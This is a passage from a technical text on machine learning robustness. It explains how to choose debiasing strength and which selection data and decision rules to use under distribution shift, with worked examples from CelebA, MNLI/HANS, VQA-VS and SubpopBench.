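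Keeping a default does not always avoid this problem, because an earlier researcher may have tuned it on a test set, and it may also be a poor value. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does poorly. Its setting γ controls how biased this first model becomes. The original paper fixes γ at 0.7 without describing how to select it. Shrestha and colleagues found that this value gave 86% accuracy on blond men in CelebA but low accuracy on the other groups. When all groups counted equally, γ = 0.1 worked best. They recommend that authors disclose whether they used the test distribution to select settings.

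### A separate sample from the same shift

If enough shifted data exist, part of them can be used for selection and the rest for the final test. Si and colleagues compared this approach with the alternatives on VQA-VS, a visual question answering benchmark they built with 461,124 training, 32,723 validation and 164,264 test questions, all from the same distribution. They made nine shifted sets from the test questions, one for each kind of shortcut. For each set, they grouped the questions by a feature, such as the question type or the main object in the picture, and kept those whose answers are rare within their group. They made shifted validation sets from the validation questions in the same way.

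They trained three models with four seeds each and used each kind of data to choose the training epoch. UpDn is an ordinary model, SSL is a debiasing method that pairs questions with the wrong images, and LXMERT is a larger pretrained model without debiasing. The table gives the average accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Model | Selected on shifted test sets | Selected on shifted validation sets | Selected on in-distribution validation set |
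|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 47.08 | 46.96 | 46.80 |
| UpDn with SSL | 47.32 | 47.22 | 45.62 |
| LXMERT | 53.97 | 53.88 | 53.88 |

Selecting on a separate shifted sample lowered test scores by at most 0.12 points compared with selecting on the test sets. Selecting on in-distribution data lowered the scores of the two ordinary models only a little, but it lowered SSL's by 1.7 points. SSL therefore appears 1.2 points worse than UpDn with in-distribution selection data, but slightly better with either kind of shifted data. These figures compare epochs of the same training run. Models trained with different debiasing strengths can differ more than epochs do, so the choice of selection data may matter more when selecting a strength.

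Si and colleagues argue that selection should use only in-distribution data, since information about the shift is unavailable in real applications. That standard is sensible for claims about unknown shifts. But a hospital about to install a new scanner may be able to collect labeled images from it beforehand. It then has good reason to select on some of these images, and accuracy on the rest is a fair estimate of performance on that scanner.

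The two parts should not contain near-duplicates of each other. A random split of HANS would put sentences from the same template in both parts, so the chosen strength might suit those particular templates. Putting all sentences from a template in the same part gives a stricter test. Images of one patient, or questions about one picture, should also stay together.

### A related shift

Someone without a sample of the expected shift may have data from a similar one, but a strength that works well on one shifted set can do harm on another, even if the shortcut is the same. Si and colleagues tested LPF, which reduces the influence of training examples whose answers are easy to guess from the question. A higher γ reduces that influence more.

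| Model | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-VS, question-type set | VQA-VS, average of nine shifted sets | VQA-VS, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no debiasing | 41.57 | 32.43 | 46.80 | 65.20 |
| LPF, γ = 1 | 52.07 | 29.92 | 45.03 | 62.73 |
| LPF, γ = 5 | 55.67 | 28.51 | 43.31 | 54.72 |

On VQA-CP v2, γ = 5 is best and the baseline is worst, but the order is exactly reversed on VQA-VS, even on the question-type set, which targets the same shortcut as VQA-CP v2. This is probably because avoiding common training answers raises a model's score on VQA-CP v2 but not on VQA-VS. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because each benchmark has its own training set and LPF was trained separately on each.

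Choosing the strength using several related shifts reduces the risk of fitting it to a peculiarity of one of them. DomainBed, a benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, formalizes this idea as leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, which requires training data from several sources, or domains, such as different hospitals. For each candidate setting, the procedure trains on all the domains but one, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for every domain. It then selects the setting with the highest average accuracy. With five domains and seven strengths, this takes 35 training runs per seed.

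If the best strength varies a lot depending on which domain is left out, the average is a weak guide to a new domain. The procedure also cannot detect a shortcut that works the same way in every available domain. For example, if all five hospitals photograph malignant moles next to a ruler, a model that relies on the ruler will do well whichever hospital is left out.

### In-distribution data

Held-out data from the training distribution are nearly always available, but they contain the same shortcut as the training set. In the earlier two-cue model, selecting the strength by in-distribution accuracy always leads to no debiasing and full reliance on the shortcut. More generally, when in-distribution accuracy and robustness really do conflict, selecting this way leads to a strength of zero or close to it.

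*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an extreme example. Delzer and Bender trained ordinary image classifiers on small datasets in which the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time, and kept the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. In one task, the classifier had to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. It scored 97.5% on the validation set and 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size. On tissue images from two hospitals, where colour differences between the hospitals were the shortcut, the scores were 99.0% and 55.3%.

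In-distribution data are still useful for measuring how much a debiasing term lowers in-distribution accuracy. They can rule out strengths that lower it unacceptably and reveal failed training runs, but they give little information about how much the term improves robustness to shift.

### Group-labeled data

In-distribution data become more informative if each example also has a label for the shortcut feature. The researcher can then choose the strength with the highest worst-group accuracy. This strength is usually higher than the one that maximizes overall accuracy, because a drop in accuracy on common groups doesn't affect the choice until one of them becomes the worst group.

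Many methods that claim to work without group labels still need them for model selection. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which introduced JTT, assumes no group labels in the training set but tunes the method on a small validation set that has them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that several similar methods do the same. According to *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), these few labeled examples are critical to the methods' worst-group performance.

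Results from Yang and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training algorithms on 12 datasets in their benchmark, SubpopBench. Following DomainBed's procedure, they tried 16 random combinations of settings for each algorithm, selected the best one and retrained with it using three seeds. JTT's settings included the extra weight on misclassified examples, which ranged from 1 to about 316.

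JTT does not use group labels in training, so differences between its scores in the benchmark mainly reflect the selection method. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 70.0% when Yang and colleagues selected by worst-group accuracy on the test set and 48.3% when they selected without group labels. The 70.0% figure is optimistic because they selected on the test set, and its standard deviation is 10.2 points. On Waterbirds, the two scores were almost the same, at 72.0% and 71.2%.

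*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) similarly reports that, on CelebA, many methods that infer groups during training do worse than ordinary training if they have no group-labeled validation data.

Recent comparisons still depend on group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) compares its method with nine other debiasing methods on images. None of the nine uses group labels in the training set, but five use them in the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026) also used group labels to select the settings of four of the five methods they tested.

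For some text shortcuts, group labels take almost no effort to produce, because a short program can detect negation words or calculate word overlap. But the groups may still be tiny. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI, a held-out set of 10,000 pairs would contain only about seven that contradict the overlap rule.

### How many examples a group needs

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a group of 100 examples and an accuracy of 80%, this gives

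√(0.8 · 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so a group of this size cannot settle a choice between strengths that score 80% and 83%. Testing both models on the same examples helps, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. But if they disagree on 10 of the 100, the standard error of the difference is still about 3 points. Reducing the standard error of a single accuracy to 1 point would take 1,600 examples.

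Even a large dataset can have few validation examples from its rarest group. In SubpopBench, if that group makes up the same share of the validation set as of the training set, it has about 610 validation examples in MNLI, 170 in CelebA and 67 in CheXpert. At 80% accuracy on the group, the standard errors of the measured accuracy are 1.6, 3.1 and 4.9 percentage points. Blond men, the rarest group in CelebA, make up 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, so finding 100 more by random sampling would require labeling about 11,700 images.

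Worst-group accuracy is also unreliable because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups and each group has 100 examples, the lowest measured score will be about 76% on average. The group that appears worst can also change by chance from one debiasing strength to the next.

Delzer and Bender studied selection with far fewer examples. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each minority group. They selected models by average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. Misclassifying one minority image lowers this score by 12.5 points. In the datasets with two minority groups, misclassifying one majority image lowers it by about 0.26 points.

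With two minority groups, the choice therefore depends largely on the four minority images. A model that is right on half of all minority images would classify all four correctly about 6% of the time, while one that is right on 80% would get at least one wrong 59% of the time. In a search over many settings, a poor model can easily score higher than a good one.

Delzer and Bender found that the setting with the best validation accuracy was not always the best on test data. One method they tested, P-ClArC, removes the shortcut's direction from the internal features at a chosen layer of the network. On CelebA's blond-hair task, in one version of the dataset, validation accuracy was highest with the removal at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6. On images of ovarian follicles, the selected model had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while another setting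 would have given 81.1%.

The same difficulty affected the choice of λ in RR-ClArC, which penalizes the model's sensitivity to the shortcut's direction. Delzer and Bender searched values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million, along with several other settings. On one version of the squares dataset, the three best candidates had identical validation scores, so they averaged the three test scores. When they repeated the experiment with automatically generated group labels, average group accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. Those labels were almost identical to the true ones, so better labels cannot explain the improvement.

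Training each setting with more seeds does not solve this problem, because every run is evaluated on the same few validation images. Cross-validation helps somewhat, because it can use each labeled minority image for validation once. With ten such images in total, this lowers the standard error at 80% accuracy from 28 points to about 13, which is still too large for comparing neighbouring strengths.

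### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class accuracy requires only the ordinary class labels. It is also less noisy than worst-group accuracy, since a class usually has many more examples than its rarest group.

Yang and colleagues tested it as a way to decide when to stop training. They compared each stopping rule with an ideal one that picks the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy two of the rules lost compared with the ideal rule.

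| Dataset | Highest worst-class accuracy | Highest overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| MetaShift | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average of all 12 datasets | 2.4 | 10.2 |

On six datasets that Yang and colleagues highlight, the average losses are 1.8 and 15.0 points. On 10 of the 12 datasets, worst-class accuracy was the best selection rule they tried. They also report that when validation group labels are missing, selecting by worst-class accuracy loses less than 2 points on average across methods.

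These results are weaker evidence about shortcuts than they appear. In the first four datasets in the table, one class is much more common than the other. A model can reach high overall accuracy on them while doing poorly on the rare class, and worst-class accuracy detects this whether or not a shortcut is involved. CheXpert defines its groups by race and gender, and MIMICNotes by gender alone, but these features carry almost no information about the label. On MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the two rules give similar results. Waterbirds is also an easy case, because its creators balanced the backgrounds within each class of the validation set.

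Worst-class accuracy can help choose the strength when the worst group belongs to the class with the lowest accuracy. In CelebA, blond men are only about 6% of the blond class, but a strength that makes the model predict "blond" more often tends to improve accuracy on both blond women and blond men. Accuracy on the whole class is therefore a partial guide to accuracy on blond men.

Selecting on worst-class accuracy fails when each class has a rare group of its own. Suppose that 98% of the examples in both classes fit the shortcut. A baseline with 99% accuracy on these examples and 10% on the rest has a worst-class accuracy of 97.2%. A debiased model with accuracies of 94% and 80% on the same two groups has a worst-class accuracy of 93.7%, so the rule selects the baseline. HANS-style word overlap in MNLI is similar because so few examples contradict the shortcut that they barely affect the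 accuracy of any class.

JTT's 48.3% on CelebA came from selecting among 16 combinations of settings by worst-class accuracy. That is about 22 points lower than with test-set selection, a much larger loss than the 5 points in the table. A rule that works for choosing when to stop one training run may therefore work less well for choosing a strength.

Some recent methods use only class labels throughout. Ye and colleagues first train a model to estimate its own uncertainty. They then retrain its last layer on half of the validation set, giving more weight to mistakes the model is uncertain about, and use the other half to select settings by worst-class accuracy. The table compares their method's worst-group accuracy with that of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on validation data with group labels.

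| Dataset | Ye and colleagues, no group labels | DFR, validation group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| MNLI | 74.5 | 70.8 |
| CivilComments | 80.2 | 81.8 |

The largest loss is again on CelebA. This comparison mixes the effect of selection with differences between the methods, but Ye and colleagues also list results for one method, BAM, with and without group labels for selection. On MNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 71.2% with group labels and 70.8% without. On CivilComments, it was 79.3% in both cases.

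When BAM has no group labels, it selects by the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. This rule is riskier than worst-class accuracy, because a model that is equally bad on every class also has a small difference. In SubpopBench, the rule lost 5.5 points on average over the 12 datasets and 27.2 on NICO++, which has 60 classes.

### Groups inferred by a model

Another way to avoid labeling groups by hand is to infer them with a model. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and selects the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst-performing cluster.

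*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) also uses inferred groups for selection. Its method retrains the last layer on examples with very high and very low loss. The settings to select are the number of examples taken from each end and the strength λ of an L1 penalty. The best and worst combinations of these settings differed in worst-group validation accuracy by about 10 points on Waterbirds, 16 on CelebA and 25 on UrbanCars. On most datasets, though, several combinations did nearly as well as the best, so a coarse search is enough.

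Selecting on inferred groups favours strengths that protect the groups the model finds. If these match the real groups, the result should be close to selection with true labels. Otherwise, the highest-scoring strength may do nothing to reduce reliance on the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender tested this with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the model and clusters the heatmaps. It worked well on the squares, where the shortcut was simple. On photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. SpRAy placed 30 images in one of the minority groups, but only 20% of them belonged there. On the blond-hair task, they could not get usable groups, and the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to draw the clusters by hand on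 plots of the data.

On the watermarked faces, RR-ClArC reached an average group accuracy of 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with inferred ones. Yet one of the 20 candidates with the best validation scores with inferred labels would have done about as well on the test set as the best model with true labels. Training with inferred labels had therefore produced a good model, but the researchers missed it because the validation labels were inaccurate. On the follicles, selection with inferred labels was close to random, and the chosen model scored 68.8%, compared with 72.5% for the uncorrected model.

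An expert's time may be better spent checking the model's behaviour than repairing clusters. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), another method in the same study, alters images until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. Feedback accuracy is the share of cases in which the teacher agrees that it has. Delzer and Bender used this measure to choose how long to train, without any group labels, and CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of nine datasets. But the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. CFKD also adds the altered images to the training set, so its success does not come from selection alone.

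### Matching the selection data to what is known

The best available choice depends on how much someone knows about the shift and which data they can obtain.

| What is known | Selection data | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| A labeled sample from the expected shift exists | Part of that sample, plus in-distribution data to measure the loss | Near-duplicates in the part kept for the final test |
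| The shortcut is known and easy to alter | Held-out examples with the shortcut randomised, such as birds pasted onto random backgrounds | Signs of editing that the model could use as a new cue |
| The shortcut is known and easy to label, but hard to alter | Group-labeled held-out data | Groups with fewer than a few hundred examples |
| Only similar shifts are available | Several shifted sets, leaving out one at a time | A best strength that changes with the set left out |
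| Someone suspects a shortcut but cannot identify it | Worst-class accuracy, or inferred groups after a person has inspected them | A rare group in every class, and clusters that reflect an unrelated feature |
| Nothing is known about the shift | In-distribution data, used only to limit the loss | A default strength that someone tuned on a test set |

Teams often overlook the second option. A team that knows the shortcut may be able to make thousands of altered examples for less than it would cost to find a hundred natural ones. It can then use a small natural sample to check whether the strengths chosen on altered data also help on real cases.

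When a team knows nothing about the shift, no selection data can show that debiasing is worthwhile. The team can set a low debiasing strength in advance and check that it reduces in-distribution accuracy only slightly, or it can keep the baseline until it has evidence of a particular shortcut.

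## Choosing a point on the curve

For any two strengths left after discarding the dominated settings, one has higher in-distribution accuracy and the other has higher accuracy under shift. Ranking them therefore requires a decision rule, which adds an assumption about deployment or a statement of what matters most. Javaloy, Vergari and Valera (2025) point out in *COPA* that anyone who selects a model on several metrics has used some way of comparing them, explicitly or not.

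The rules in this section all use one set of results from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, who trained BERT on MNLI with debiased focal loss and a bias-only model whose inputs were word overlap and similar features. The scores are averages over four runs, and the HANS scores include standard deviations across those runs.

| Setting | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (γ = 0) | 84.51 | 61.88 ± 1.9 |
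| γ = 2 | 83.95 | 69.26 ± 0.2 |
| γ = 3 | 82.76 | 71.95 ± 1.4 |

Each of the three settings is the best choice under some rule.

| Rule | Setting selected |
|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy if 5% of cases resemble HANS | Baseline |
| Highest expected accuracy if 20% do | γ = 2 |
| Highest expected accuracy if 50% do | γ = 3 |
| Highest accuracy on the worse of the two test sets | γ = 3 |
| Smallest maximum regret, any share possible | γ = 3 |
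| Smallest maximum regret, share at most 20% | γ = 2 |
| Highest HANS accuracy with at most 1 point lost on MNLI | γ = 2 |
| Closest to the best score on both sets, in percentage points | γ = 3 |
| The same, with both axes scaled to the same range | γ = 2 |

### Expected accuracy and the break-even share

Let A(λ) be in-distribution accuracy and S(λ) shifted accuracy. If a share q of deployment cases resembles the shifted test set and the rest resemble the training data, expected accuracy is

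E(λ) = (1 − q) · A(λ) + q · S(λ)

At q = 5%, this gives 83.38% for the baseline, 83.22% for γ = 2 and 82.22% for γ = 3, so the baseline is narrowly the best.

To compare two strengths without fixing q, suppose the higher one loses L points in distribution and gains G points under shift. It has the higher expected accuracy when q · G is greater than (1 − q) · L. The two are equal at the break-even share:

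q* = L / (L + G)

| Change | L | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline to γ = 2 | 0.56 | 7.38 | 7% |
| γ = 2 to γ = 3 | 1.19 | 2.69 | 31% |

The baseline is therefore best when q is below 7%, γ = 2 when it is between 7% and 31%, and γ = 3 above that. The same comparison can include other methods, such as the product of experts that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained, which scored 84.19% on MNLI and 66.31% on HANS. No other setting dominates it, but it is the best choice only if q is between 6.7% and 7.5%.

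The break-even share also depends heavily on the main model. For debiased focal loss with γ = 2 on SNLI and its hard set, it is 28% with BERT and 72% with the older InferSent encoder.

*Model Selection using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) notes that many standard selection methods are weighted sums with different weights, and that practitioners usually recommend varying the weights to see whether the decision holds. Calculating break-even shares makes this check in one step. A team then needs to know only which range q falls in, rather than its exact value.

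#### Unequal costs

If an error on a shifted case costs c times as much as an ordinary error, G counts c times and the formula becomes

q* = L / (L + c · G)

At q = 5%, γ = 2 is better than the baseline when c is above about 1.4, and γ = 3 is better than γ = 2 when c is above about 8.4.

One kind of error on HANS may also be worse than the other. Averaged over HANS's sentence patterns, γ = 2 raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 25.4% to 48.5% but lowered it on entailed pairs from 98.4% to 90.0%. If missing a real entailment is more than 2.8 times as bad as asserting a false one, the baseline is better even on HANS.

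Another weakness of expected accuracy is that it is the same whether 100 errors are spread over all users or concentrated on one small group.

#### How firm the break-even shares are

The 7% break-even share depends on a loss of only 0.56 points in MNLI accuracy. If that accuracy varies between runs by about 0.3 points, as in earlier experiments, a rough 95% interval for the loss is 0.14 to 0.98 points. With the HANS gain held fixed, the break-even share could then be from 2% to 12%.

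A different in-distribution test set also changes the answer. The scores above come from MNLI's matched development set, which has the same genres of text as the training data. On the mismatched set, which has other genres, γ = 2 lost only 0.23 points, so the break-even share falls to 3%. At q = 5%, γ = 2 now has higher expected accuracy than the baseline.

The HANS score for γ = 3 is probably too high, because Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used HANS scores to choose it from 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. They did this to compare fairly with Clark and colleagues, who had also tuned on the test set. If all five settings were equally good and their scores varied as much as those for γ = 3, the best of five four-run averages would be about 0.8 points too high. Subtracting 0.8 points from the HANS score raises the second break-even share from 31% to 39%.

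Finally, a point of accuracy means something different on MNLI than on HANS. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so the researchers counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment on HANS. A model that confuses those two labels loses accuracy on MNLI but not on HANS. A team that only needs to know whether one sentence implies another should score both sets with two labels before calculating L and G.

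### Estimating the shifted share

The most direct way to estimate q is to label a random sample of deployment cases and count those that resemble the shifted set. If 20 of 400 do, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7%, which just reaches the first break-even share. At the same rate, a sample of 1,000 narrows the interval to 3.6% to 6.4%. If a sample of 300 contains no such case, q is probably below 1%.

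A team could instead compare the candidate models directly on the sample, without estimating q, but this takes far more labels when the models have similar accuracy. If the baseline and γ = 2 disagree on 10% of cases, confirming a 0.16-point difference at two standard errors would take over 150,000 labeled examples. The break-even method needs fewer because the two accuracies come from large existing test sets, and the new sample is needed only to estimate q. Near the break-even share, choosing the wrong model also lowers accuracy very little.

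Estimating q requires labeling high-overlap pairs as well as counting them, because a count alone would badly overestimate q if most of those pairs are entailed. Half of the pairs in HANS are non-entailed, but McCoy and colleagues' counts imply that only about 11% of the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap are. If accuracy on each label is the same as on HANS, γ = 2 improves accuracy on high-overlap pairs only when more than 27% of them are non-entailed.

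The sample should cover the places where the model will run. Before training a model for all US hospitals, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues suggest labeling data from 100 of them chosen at random (*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, 2022). They propose this for a different rule, but the same sample would show the average of q and how much it varies between hospitals. Expected accuracy depends only on the average, provided the accuracies on ordinary and shifted cases stay the same, while other rules also use the variation.

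### Adversaries who choose the inputs

Using a fixed q assumes that the inputs do not depend on the model. But someone trying to fool a spam filter or a content moderation system can look for inputs that the model gets wrong and send more of them. The shifted share q then depends on the debiasing strength, because a model with an obvious weakness attracts more attacks. A q measured before deployment, or while a different model was running, is out of date as soon as attackers respond.

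Attackers also tend to choose inputs that the model gets wrong, so their inputs aren't an average sample of the shifted set. In the HANS category where the models of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did worst, the baseline scored 7.2% and γ = 2 scored 24.3%. Suppose that 5% of inputs come from attackers who use only this category. Expected accuracy is then 80.6% for the baseline and 81.0% for γ = 2, so γ = 2 is now ahead even though the share of shifted inputs is still 5%. The two break even when such attacks make up about 3% of inputs.

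Teney and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as an extreme form of distribution shift. The relevant measure is accuracy on the worst inputs an attacker can produce against the particular model. An attack set built from the baseline's errors will overstate the debiased model's robustness, because attackers would search again for that model's own errors. In a fair comparison, attackers have the same time and access against the model trained at each candidate strength.

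### Worst-group accuracy

This rule needs no q. It selects the strength with the highest accuracy on its worst group:

maximise over λ: min over g of Acc_g(λ)

Yang and colleagues state that maximising worst-group accuracy assumes the deployment data can be any mixture of the groups. The worst possible mixture then consists entirely of the group with the highest error, because an average can never be worse than its worst part. Maximising worst-group accuracy therefore protects against every mixture.

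With MNLI and HANS as the two groups, HANS has the lower score at every strength, so the rule selects γ = 3. It would still select γ = 3 if the MNLI score there were 72%, because a loss that leaves the minimum unchanged doesn't affect the choice. The rule is reasonable when one group could make up most of the cases at some site, or when each group is entitled to adequate service, but it is a poor guide when the worst group is rare everywhere and the loss to everyone else is large.

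The rule can protect against using a shortcut in reverse if the groups include examples that fit the shortcut. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses an extreme case in which training contains only groups that fit the shortcut. The unseen groups are the worst if the model relies on the shortcut in its usual direction, but the seen groups become the worst if it does so in reverse. In the focal-loss sweep by Rajič and colleagues, the entailed HANS pairs, which fit the shortcut, became the worst group at γ = 10. Their accuracy was lower than that of the worst group at γ = 5, so the rule favours γ = 5 over γ = 10.

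Ye and colleagues also report the gap between average and worst-group accuracy and treat a small gap as a sign of robustness. The gap is less useful on its own because it can shrink when average accuracy falls. From γ = 2 to γ = 3, the difference between the MNLI and HANS scores shrinks by 3.9 points, but 1.2 of those points come from a drop in the MNLI score.

#### When worst-group accuracy and precision conflict

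In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with other measures across many trained models. Worst-group accuracy rose with accuracy on a group-balanced test set, but it had a strong negative linear correlation with worst-case precision on the representative datasets they plotted. For each label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest of these shares. Several other measures also got worse as worst-group accuracy improved.

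This is likely when a label is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a disease. One model detects 50 of them and raises 18 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients. A second model detects 85 and raises 135 false alarms.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients with the disease | 50% | 85% |
| Accuracy on healthy patients | 98% | 85% |
| Precision of a positive result | 74% | 39% |

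The second model has much better worst-class accuracy, but most of its positive results are wrong. Upweighting, or any other debiasing term that makes a model predict a rare label more often, can have this effect. Yang and colleagues consider the conflict alarming for medical diagnosis and recommend against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure. Their correlation is across different models and methods, so it does not show that raising one term's strength always lowers precision. A team can check whether it does by recording precision at every strength in the sweep, and can require a minimum precision if false alarms would cause serious problems.

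### Minimax regret when the shifted share is unknown

Regret is the accuracy lost by not having chosen the best setting for the q that actually occurs. Minimax regret selects the strength whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise over λ: max over q of [max over λ′ of E(λ′) − E(λ)]

For each strength, expected accuracy is linear in q, so a setting's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range of q. If q can be anything from 0 to 100%, finding that regret only requires comparing the setting's MNLI score with the best MNLI score and its HANS score with the best HANS score.

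| Setting | Regret at q = 0 | Regret at q = 100% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10.07 | 10.07 |
| γ = 2 | 0.56 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| γ = 3 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |

The rule selects γ = 3 only because it allows for very high values of q. If the team is sure that q is below 14%, the rule selects the baseline. It selects γ = 2 for an upper limit between 14% and 76%, and γ = 3 for a higher limit. Few applications of MNLI-style inference would consist mostly of HANS-like pairs, so a plausible upper limit matters more here than the formula. The choice is also sensitive to noise. If the true HANS accuracy at γ = 3 were 71.0% or lower, γ = 2 would be at least as good even with no limit on q.

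Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed a training method based on the same principle. They define regret as a model's error on a distribution minus the lowest error any model in its class could reach there. They contrast their method with minimising the worst-case error, which can concentrate on whichever distribution has the most noise.

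In one example, the task is to estimate the mean of two distributions, with squared error. The first distribution always gives 0.1, and the second gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Error on the first | Error on the second | Worst error | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

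Minimising the worst error selects 0.6, even though 0.25 of the error on the second distribution is noise that no estimate can remove. Minimax regret selects 0.3, which is nearly as good on the second distribution and much better on the first. Because such noise raises the error but not the regret, a shifted test set with many wrong labels can determine which value minimises the worst error but have little influence on minimax regret.

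Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which alternatives are available. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three models. The first has errors of 0 and 1 on the two distributions, the second has 0.5 and 0.9, and the third has slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. Minimax regret selects the second model because its error on the first distribution is slightly lower than the third's. Worst-case error selects the third, which they call arguably the right choice. In the BERT results, adding a model that scores 87% on MNLI and 50% on HANS would change the minimax-regret choice from γ = 3 to γ = 2, even though nobody would select the added model.

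### Quantile risk across many sites

When a model will run at many sites, such as hospitals or camera traps, the average site may be too optimistic a guide and the worst site too pessimistic. Eastwood and colleagues minimise a quantile of the error instead. For a chosen probability α, the method looks for the model with the smallest t such that

P(error at a random site ≤ t) ≥ α

Here α = 0.5 gives the error at a typical site, and α = 1 gives the worst-case error. This α describes how cautious the choice is and is not the multiplier α from product of experts.

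Suppose an ordinary model has an error rate of 4% at eight of ten hospitals, 12% at the ninth and 20% at the tenth, while a debiased model has 8% at all ten. The ordinary model has the lower average error, at 6.4%, and is also better at α = 0.8, where its error is 4%. At α = 0.9, its error is 12%, so the debiased model is better.

Eastwood and colleagues put the quantile into the training objective, but they note that the distribution of errors over sites is useful for evaluating models however they were trained. A practitioner can therefore also use it to rank the strengths in a sweep. The MNLI and HANS results can't be used this way, because two test sets are not a sample of sites.

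Eastwood and colleagues tested the rule on OGB-MolPCBA, a collection of molecules divided into tens of thousands of domains by structure. Training with α = 0.99 raised the average loss slightly, from 0.051 to 0.053, and cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from hundreds of camera traps, training with α = 0.9 lowered the 90th percentile of the loss from 2.73 to 1.81. It also lowered the average loss, from 1.31 to 0.98, so average performance and robustness did not conflict in that case. The researchers suggest this may be because the 48 test cameras are too few or unrepresentative of the training cameras.

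The rule needs many sites. With ten random sites, there is a 35% chance that none belongs to the worst tenth, so the sample gives little information about α = 0.9. With 30 sites, the chance falls to 4%. The sites must also be random draws from those where the model will run. Eastwood and colleagues, who describe their approach as non-adversarial, admit that this is rarely true because hospitals, for example, share funders and suppliers.

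A shortcut that helps at every sampled site is a further problem. In one version of Colored-MNIST, colour predicted the label with 80% and 90% reliability in the two training sets, but the relationship was reversed in the test set. Group DRO, which minimises the error on the worse training set, reached only 29.0% test accuracy, about the same as ordinary training. The quantile method reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a model trained on grey digits. This method smooths the distribution of training errors so that it extends beyond the worst one observed, and a very high α then favours models whose error is the same everywhere. The quantile method worked only after an initial period of ordinary training, without which accuracy was 53.4%.

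### A cap on the in-distribution loss

Many teams have a performance target for ordinary cases and want as much robustness as that target allows. The rule is

maximise S(λ) subject to A(0) − A(λ) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest acceptable loss. A one-point cap selects γ = 2, a two-point cap γ = 3 and a half-point cap the baseline. The rule assumes that someone can justify ε without knowing how much robustness it buys.

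A cap on the loss of in-distribution accuracy can also select a larger λ that barely improves robustness. On the "other" questions in VQA-CP, a cap of 2.3 points would select λ = 4, although accuracy under shift is only 0.1 points higher than at λ = 2. A simple safeguard is to calculate the share of shifted cases at which the last increase in λ breaks even. Going from λ = 2 to λ = 4 is worthwhile only if more than about 86% of cases are shifted.

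A cap of zero is a common special case. Teney and colleagues criticise a comparison of image models that discarded every model with less than the highest in-distribution accuracy. Such a comparison cannot show whether any model with lower in-distribution accuracy is more robust.

A team can instead set a minimum for accuracy under shift and maximise in-distribution accuracy. Agarwal and Zhang interpret invariant risk minimization this way, as minimising error on the pooled training data among models whose regret in every environment is below a limit. A team can also set a minimum for each accuracy. With minimums of 83.5% on MNLI and 65% on HANS, only γ = 2 qualifies. If several settings qualify, the team still needs a way to choose among them, and if none does, the method is not good enough for the purpose.

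### The knee of the curve

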